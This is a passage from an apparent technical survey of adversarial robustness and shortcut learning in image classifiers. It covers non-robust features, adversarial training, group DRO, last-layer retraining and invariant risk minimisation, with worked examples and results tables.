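Let Δ(x) be the set of changes that an attacker may make to the input x, such as all changes below a certain size. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to every input:

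E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0.

For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number averages 0.02 when the label is +1 and −0.02 when it is −1, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single number matches the label only 50.8% of the time, but the sign of their sum matches it 87% of the time. After scaling, the sum has a usefulness, or correlation with the label, of 0.74. If an attacker moves every number by 0.04 against the label, a small change compared with the noise, the correlation becomes −0.74 and the sign of the sum matches the label only 13% of the time. The same attack would hardly affect a single input that equalled the label, since it would only move that input from 1 to 0.96.

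The ordinary training loss depends on how well features predict the label, not on how easily someone could reverse them. ERM therefore favours the single input over the sum only if the single input predicts the label better.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features should point to the right answer. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

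1. They trained a ResNet-50 on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they always took the next class in the list, so that cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
3. They changed the image by 100 steps of gradient descent on its pixels, so that the network would classify it as the target class. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, could not exceed 0.5 on a scale where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, that is about 2 of the 255 steps in brightness.
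4. They labelled the changed image with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone.
6. They tested it on ordinary, unmodified test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A network trained on it still classified many ordinary images correctly. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

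| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The result also does not depend on the particular test set, since the networks of Ilyas and colleagues scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers collected later.

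### Why random and shifted targets give different results

With random targets, what a person sees in the image is unrelated to the new label, so it neither helps nor misleads the new network. With shifted targets, what a person sees predicts the new label perfectly in training but gives the wrong answer on ordinary images. Every training image labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned this rule would call ordinary cats deer. The network can classify ordinary images correctly only if it relies more on the non-robust features than on this rule.

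The two versions also differ in how much robust information the perturbation can add. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain this with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1 towards the target. With random targets, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the new label and ends with a correlation of 0.1, a weak but correct signal from which a network could learn to recognise cats. With shifted targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", so the correlation starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, which leaves the feature associated with the wrong class.

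Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect. He took the ten provably robust features of a linear classifier, trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It scored 23.5% when trained on the random-target images and 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the shifted images. Robust features may therefore account for some of the 63.3% accuracy obtained with the random-target images. Goh used only linear features, so his 23.5% is a weak lower bound on their contribution. The 43.7% obtained with the shifted images is lower but is better evidence for non-robust features.

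Another check supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network trained on shifted targets gave test images their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time, so the invisible features had more influence than the visible ones. When the researchers made the perturbations with a network trained to resist attacks, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, so the network trained on the resulting images had mostly learned the visible rule.

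The shifted version also helps answer an objection to the definitions. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls them vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under them. Adding a term that is useless on ordinary data but very sensitive to small changes to a robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, produces a feature that is useful and non-robust, but only the ear makes it useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definitions allow such features, but reply that an attack on one would change only the useless term, so a network trained on shifted targets would link ears to the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. The experiment therefore gives evidence of non-robust features that are useful without relying on a robust one, which is more specific than the definitions require.

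### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

The standard way to stop a network from using non-robust features is adversarial training. It replaces the average loss with the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over the weights: E[max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

In practice, each training step starts with an attack that searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, usually by several steps of gradient ascent on the pixels. The training algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Because the attack adapts to the network, it can target patterns that the network starts to rely on.

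Developers have to specify Δ(x) in advance, including how they measure the size of a change and how large it may be, but they do not have to know or specify which features the network uses. In the example with 3,072 numbers, an equal weight w on every number adds 0.02 × 3,072 × w to the average margin, while an attacker who may change each number by up to 0.04 can subtract 0.04 × 3,072 × w. Any weight on the sum then raises the expected loss, so adversarial training removes it. If the attacker may change each number by only 0.01, the sum still helps and the network will keep using it. The choice of Δ(x) therefore determines which features the network keeps using.

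Removing a useful feature usually costs accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues worked out a case in which the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The standard classifier gives direction i a weight of μᵢ divided by its variance. Adversarial training learns the same mean but replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. The extra terms matter most when v is small, so the classifier reduces its weight on directions in which the data vary little.

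In this example, two directions predict the label equally well. One has mean 1 and variance 1, and the other has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The table compares the standard classifier with the one the formula gives for λ = 10.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two directions | 1 / 10 | 0.84 / 0.73 |
| Accuracy on ordinary data | 92% | 86% |
| Change needed to misclassify an average example | 0.20 | 0.82 |

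The attacker now needs a change about four times as large, but the classifier has lost six percentage points of accuracy because it makes little use of a good predictor.

This loss of accuracy also occurs on real images, and grows with the strength of the attack used in training. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard network classified 76.2% of the validation images correctly. Adversarially trained networks scored 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8% as the size of the allowed change rose from 0.5 to 1 to 3. But adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one boundary is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, while ordinary training finds another that is accurate but not robust. In such a case, adversarial training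 makes the network robust without making it less accurate.

### Images rebuilt from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data, so that ordinary training would produce a robust network. For each training image, they recorded an adversarially trained network's activations in the last layer before the output. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the result the first image's label. Any features that the adversarially trained network ignores should come from the random image, where they are unrelated to the label.

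As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a standard network. The table shows how networks trained on these data did on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, with and without an attack.

| Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
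| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row is evidence that vulnerability depends on the data and not only on the training method, because only the images changed. The last row is another case of a network learning from patterns people cannot see. Its training images mostly still looked like the random images they started from, but the network classified 87.7% of the test set correctly.

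The robustness in the third row is well below that of adversarial training, and later attacks reduced it further. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks developed by other researchers. One network trained on such rebuilt images classified only 12.4% of the test images correctly when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 brightness steps. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust, and that some of the weakness must lie in the model.

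Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their replication, the network trained on rebuilt images scored 2.0% under changes of up to 8 brightness steps, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. When they used the weaker network to rebuild the images again, the new images looked like their random starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network. This suggests that the weaker network had learned non-robust features, even from images meant to contain none. A dataset does not determine how a network will process it, so filtering the images is a less dependable remedy than changing the loss.

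### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection, including X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. They changed each pixel value by at most 4 brightness steps and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five sets. The networks scored 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gets 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gets 50%.

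They also trained networks adversarially and tested them on ordinary images and on corrupted ones, with altered contrast, noise, blur or compression.

| | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, corrupted | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points across the five sets. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in every set except PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice between standard and adversarial training depends on where a hospital will use the network. Non-robust features improve accuracy in a clinic whose scans always match the training data, but relying on them may reduce accuracy by far more in a clinic with blurred or noisy scans.

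Two features of the study limit this conclusion. It used only random targets, so some of the 59.2% could come from the leakage that Goh measured. The corruptions are also artificial, and several directly damage fine detail. Ilyas and colleagues expected noise to affect non-robust features more than robust ones, so a gain on noisy images does not imply a similar gain on scans from another hospital. Mouton and colleagues say that independently collected data would be a useful test, and that adding corrupted images to ordinary training might narrow the gap.

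### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new network can learn from. He trained a target network and ten others like it. To try to rule out any feature the networks share, he searched for input changes that would fool the target while the other ten still gave the correct answer. The changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the intended wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks.

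He then repeated the shifted-target experiment with these examples. The new network gave ordinary test images their true label 2.5% of the time and the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had learned the visible rule because the perturbations contained no other rule for it to learn. With standard attacks of the same size, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile direction. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but fitting the wrong labels made it fragile. Fitting wrong labels is a form of the memorisation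 that Puli and colleagues studied in connection with shortcuts.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to exclude such cases. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, so adversarial examples would remain even if developers removed every other flaw. Attacks made for one network often fool others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to features the networks share. Among the five types of network they tested, those that learned most from the shifted-target images were also the ones that attacks on the original network fooled most often. Engstrom and colleagues say Nakkiran's result strengthens this link, because his examples do not fool other networks, and networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images.

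Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. For each attack on a network, they compared responses to the original and altered images in four other networks, trained identically from different random starting weights. They scaled the difference in responses so that 1 is the typical difference between two ordinary images of the classes involved. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

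On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most one brightness step. The share fell to 40% at three steps and to 0.2% at eight. So very small changes often exploit bugs, while larger ones almost always affect shared features. There is no sharp boundary between the two. The method also assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn similar features.

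The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at one brightness step from 64% to 28%, but the average change needed to alter shared features stayed at about 3 steps. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13 steps and also gave some protection against bugs. This is good evidence for Engstrom and colleagues' argument that removing bugs does not make the learned features more robust.

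### Usefulness outside supervised training

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are truly useful, arguing that a useful feature should help under several kinds of training. They compared supervised training with three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. For each method, they trained a network on images rebuilt from robust or non-robust features, then trained a linear classifier on its internal activations. They divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy with ordinary images.

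Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they work only under one kind of training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.07 with contrastive learning and 0.14 with diffusion. Robust features scored 0.88, 0.78 and 0.86. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four training methods was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. Attacks transferred well between different types of supervised network but poorly between training methods.

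These results narrow the claim but do not refute it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and the non-robust features still have that correlation. Each image in this test mainly shows the unrelated image from which it was built. Training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern on top of that image, however well the pattern predicts the label. The low scores may therefore reflect which features these methods tend to learn rather than how informative the non-robust features are.

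### Superposition as a cause

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store information. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them activation directions that are not at right angles to one another. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is harmless on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features whose effects on a target feature add up. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 activates the target by 0.5.

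They tested this in a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, the model packed more of them into the same units (superposition) and usually became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition, so in this model a change in either one changes the other.

To study superposition in real networks, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features, on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Images altered by a standard attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary images did. These results suggest that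 adversarial training and attacks may affect superposition. But nobody can yet vary superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust, or how much of the vulnerability it explains.

Gorton and Lewis's account need not conflict with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It also has to explain why a new network can learn from mislabelled images, and they suggest that the perturbations activate mixtures of features that are each useful. On this view, the data contain useful features and the network makes them fragile by packing them together. Gorton and Lewis gave a theoretical argument for this explanation but did not test it separately. Superposition could also help explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since a network that packs fewer features together can represent fewer of them.

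### Errors on unmodified images

Even if non-robust features improve average accuracy, they should sometimes mislead a network, as any imperfect predictor does. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases among the 50,000 unmodified ImageNet validation images by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Only the standard network was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%. In six such comparisons, the share that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly was between 4.3% and 5.0%. They call the misleading patterns in these images "natural jammers".

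To test whether fine detail was responsible, they blurred the images with a filter that removes high frequencies. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, up from 0%. With a stronger filter, its accuracy on the images that only it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7%. Some of this change was inevitable because the researchers selected the images by whether the network was right or wrong, so its accuracy could only rise from 0% or fall from 100%.

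In a transplant experiment, the researchers took an image that both networks classified correctly and replaced its fine detail with that of a jammed image. The standard network gave the new image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of pairs. When they separated a jammed image into coarse and fine parts and recombined them, the error remained 99.9% of the time. The fine detail therefore causes the error only in combination with the rest of its own image, unlike a watermark that would have the same effect in any image.

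The errors also vary with the crop and the type of network, so they don't belong to a fixed set of difficult images. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 jammed images from the set and added 873 others. Different types of network had few jammed images in common. Two imperfect networks will always disagree on some images, so not every disagreement has to come from a non-robust feature. Still, the filtering and cropping results suggest that many of the standard network's answers depend on details of the image and can be reversed by slight changes to them.

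### How non-robust features relate to shortcuts

ERM uses non-robust features, like shortcuts, because they predict the label, even when features that people would use are available. Non-robust features can also fail when conditions change, as the corrupted medical images suggest. But unlike a shortcut, a non-robust feature can remain predictive across the whole data distribution. It becomes a shortcut only if the model will be used where attacks, noise or other conditions break its relation to the label.

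This difference affects how developers can detect the problem. In Waterbirds, testing on the minority groups exposes the shortcut. For a non-robust feature, there may be no natural counterexamples to collect, so developers have to construct them with an adversarial attack.

People also cannot see these features, so they cannot label which images contain them. This rules out corrections that rely on group labels, and it means that inspecting the data may not reveal deliberate tampering. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could perturb every training image towards the next class and keep its correct label. The images would look normal, but a network trained on them would link the non-robust features of deer to the label "cat", and those of cats to "bird". From the 43.7% result, he infers that the network would give ordinary images the label of the preceding class equally often.

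Adversarial training needs no labels for the features. It discourages a network from using features that a small change to the input can reverse, whether or not they belong to the task. In Waterbirds, replacing a lake with a forest takes a far larger change than these attacks allow, so the background is a robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and adversarial training does not directly discourage a network from using it.

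## Correcting shortcuts that are known in advance

Adversarial training does little about a shortcut such as the background in Waterbirds, but developers who already suspect the background can correct for it directly. The methods they can use depend on what they know about the shortcut and which labels they have.

| What the developers have | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Group labels for all the training data | Balancing the groups, or training to reduce the largest group loss |
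| Group labels for a small held-out set only | Retraining the last layer of a finished network, and choosing between models by worst-group accuracy |
| Environment labels, but no named shortcut | Searching for a predictor that is optimal in every environment |
| A description of the shortcut, but no labels | Training a second model that can use only the shortcut, so that the main model learns the rest |

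Group labels for a whole training set are the hardest requirement to meet. Environment labels tend to be easier to obtain, since records usually include the hospital a scan came from.

### Balancing the groups

The simplest correction removes the correlation from the training data. Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. In Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from every group equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land appears in training about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. Either way, the background agrees with the label half the time during training, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

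*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared subsampling and reweighting on a synthetic task with a core feature, a shortcut and 1,200 noise inputs. Both methods led a linear model to use the core feature, but reweighting did so only if training stopped early. With longer training, the reweighted model's worst-group accuracy fell. This fits the max-margin theory, in which removing examples changes the solution that training approaches, but reweighting them does not. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it remains effective during long training.

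The drawback of subsampling is that it discards a lot of data. MNLI has six groups, and the smallest contains 1,521 sentence pairs, so cutting every group to that size keeps about 4% of the 206,175 pairs.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Equal weights are not always the right ones, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is

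minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Minimising the highest group loss is the same as minimising the loss on the worst possible mix of the groups, since that mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

The algorithm gives each group g a weight q_g. The weights start out equal and always sum to 1. With a batch that contains examples from every group, a training step goes as follows:

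1. Compute the average loss ℓ_g on each group.
2. Multiply each q_g by e^(ηℓ_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the network's weights by a gradient step on the sum of q_g × ℓ_g.

For example, suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Old group weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
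| After multiplying by e^(0.1 × loss) | 0.510 | 0.564 |
| New group weight | 0.475 | 0.525 |

One step changes the weights only slightly, but if the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. An earlier version of group DRO selected the group with the highest loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable. For convex losses, they proved that the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

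Group DRO alone is not enough with a large network. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so it already minimises both the average loss and the largest group loss, leaving group DRO little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by raising the penalty on squared weights from its usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM and group DRO.

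| Training | Waterbirds, ERM / group DRO | CelebA, ERM / group DRO | MNLI, ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit from a stronger penalty |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the two image datasets. When a network cannot fit all the training data, ERM fits the smallest groups worst because they contribute least to the average loss. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

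Very small groups remain a problem because a low loss on 56 training images is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones. In the penalised group DRO model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point below for the largest, landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group and 0.03 to the loss for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With C = 4, performance on the larger groups began to worsen.

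Shrinking a dataset makes the problem worse. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on progressively smaller random subsets of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell substantially, even though average accuracy stayed high. A random tenth of the data would contain only five or six waterbirds on land.

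Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with reweighting, tuning both. Group DRO was a little better on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%) and CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%), and much better on MNLI (77.7% against 64.8%, which was below ERM's 66.4%). On MNLI, reweighting seems to have overemphasised the rarest group to the detriment of the others. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always does as well as group DRO, but for non-convex losses there may be no such set. The researchers constructed a non-convex example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a largest loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

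### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas deep feature reweighting needs group labels only for a small held-out set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) as a way to repair networks already trained with ERM.

The method treats a network as two parts. The lower layers turn an input into a list of numbers, the features, and the last layer gives each feature a weight for each class. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that these weights define how important each feature is for a class. Kirichenko and colleagues left the lower layers as ERM had trained them and replaced the last layer. They fitted the new one by logistic regression on a balanced subset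 of the held-out data, with equally many examples from each group. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights encouraged the new layer to drop irrelevant features. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
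| ERM | nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

These are worst-group accuracies. Average accuracy was 1 to 5 points lower than with ERM, for example 94.2% instead of 98.1% on Waterbirds. The comparison with group DRO slightly favours the new method, because it trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every method in this field needs a validation set with group labels anyway, so developers may as well train on it.

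Refitting the last layer worked significantly better on held-out balanced data than on a balanced part of the training set. A likely reason is that if the network has memorised the training exceptions, a new last layer can classify them by those memorised details and rely less on the core feature.

### Whether ERM learns the core feature

A new last layer can only reweight features that the lower layers already compute, so its success is evidence that ERM had learned features of the birds and not just of the lakes and forests behind them. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this directly by training ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the label, then testing them on birds pasted onto plain grey.

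| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All four networks recognised the birds about equally well when the images contained nothing else. Even the one trained without mismatched backgrounds scored 94.0%. The network in the last row serves as a control because it had no chance to learn the background as a shortcut. Backgrounds still lowered its accuracy by 20 points, so not every error on a mismatched image comes from a learned shortcut.

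These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core feature there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as the shortcut, and a harder image in the bottom half, as the core feature. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a logistic regression fitted to the network's features recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When the shortcut always agreed, this still worked if the bottom half showed a handwritten digit or clothing, although the original network got 0% of the worst group right. It failed only when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck.

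That exception is close to the main experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple feature accompanied complex ones throughout the data and networks ignored the complex ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar likewise assumed that exceptions to the shortcut become ever rarer. When a few per cent of the data are exceptions, ERM seems to learn the core feature fairly well but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite follow-up work by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that ERM's features are highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO.

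*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) qualifies this conclusion by pointing out that a network can discard a key attribute before its last layer. Fitting the new classifier to features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

Retraining only the last layer is also not enough to correct a network's reliance on texture. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures. Training the whole network on such images raises it to 81.4%.

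### Separating out the shortcut with a second model

Sometimes developers can say what the shortcut is but have no labels for it. For MNLI they may know that the hypothesis often gives the label away, without having marked the sentences in which it does. They can still build a model that has access to nothing else, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. A product of experts uses this bias-only model during training as follows:

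1. Train the bias-only model on the restricted input, then freeze it.
2. Train the main model on the full input, but compute the loss from a combined prediction. For each label, multiply the two models' probabilities, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1.
3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

With two labels, multiplying probabilities amounts to adding log-odds. In the earlier example, a core feature c agrees with the label 75% of the time and a shortcut s agrees 90% of the time, independently given the label. The best combined prediction has log-odds of 1.10c + 2.20s. The bias-only model already supplies 2.20s, so the loss is lowest when the main model supplies 1.10c. On its own, the main model is then right 75% of the time, whether or not the shortcut still predicts the label.

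At the first training step, the main model's output is still zero, so the combined prediction gives the shortcut's label a probability of 90%. Each example contributes to the update in proportion to the probability assigned to the wrong label, which is 0.1 where the shortcut is right and 0.9 where it is wrong. The shortcut is right on 90% of the data, so the two groups contribute 0.09 each in total, and their effects on the shortcut's weight cancel. This resembles group reweighting, with the bias-only model in place of group labels. Grunenwald and colleagues likewise describe methods with bias models as reweighting examples by how well they fit a known heuristic.

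The calculation also indicates where the method should struggle. If the bias-only model learns real evidence as well as the shortcut, the combined loss does not push the main model to learn that evidence again. If the bias-only model is always confidently right in training, the combined loss is close to zero from the start and the main model learns almost nothing. A hypothesis-only model also does not correct for the overlap rule in MNLI, which would need its own bias-only model.

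### Invariant risk minimisation

Developers who cannot name a shortcut may still know that their data came from several sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposed using the differences between sources to expose shortcuts. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is unstable, unlike the link between cows and their shape. ERM pools the photographs and loses this information.

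Their first example has two inputs, one a cause of the output Y and the other an effect of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best linear prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Of these predictions, only the one from X₁ alone is safe in a new environment where something else determines X₂.

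Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into an objective. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w that uses them. With R_e for the risk in environment e,

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them

A representation that includes an unstable feature violates the condition, because each environment would call for a different weight on that feature. Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty. In this practical version, called IRMv1, Φ produces the final output and w is just a number that multiplies it:

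minimise over Φ: the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

If the slope is not zero, making all the outputs larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment, so the model is not optimal there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues created for this work, shows how the penalty works. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training environment and 90% of the other, while the digit's shape agrees in 75% of both. A model that uses only colour, with 85% confidence to match its accuracy on the pooled data, is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, so its penalty is 0.015λ. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has no penalty, but its loss summed over the environments is 1.12, compared with 0.85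 for the colour model. The shape model therefore has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 19.

| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy when colour agrees with only 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments were enough for a single shortcut, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that more shortcuts require more environments. In their model, the core features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the average values of the shortcuts vary. When the inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise it relies on shortcuts, and a predictor that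 uses only shortcuts can even satisfy IRM's constraints with a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

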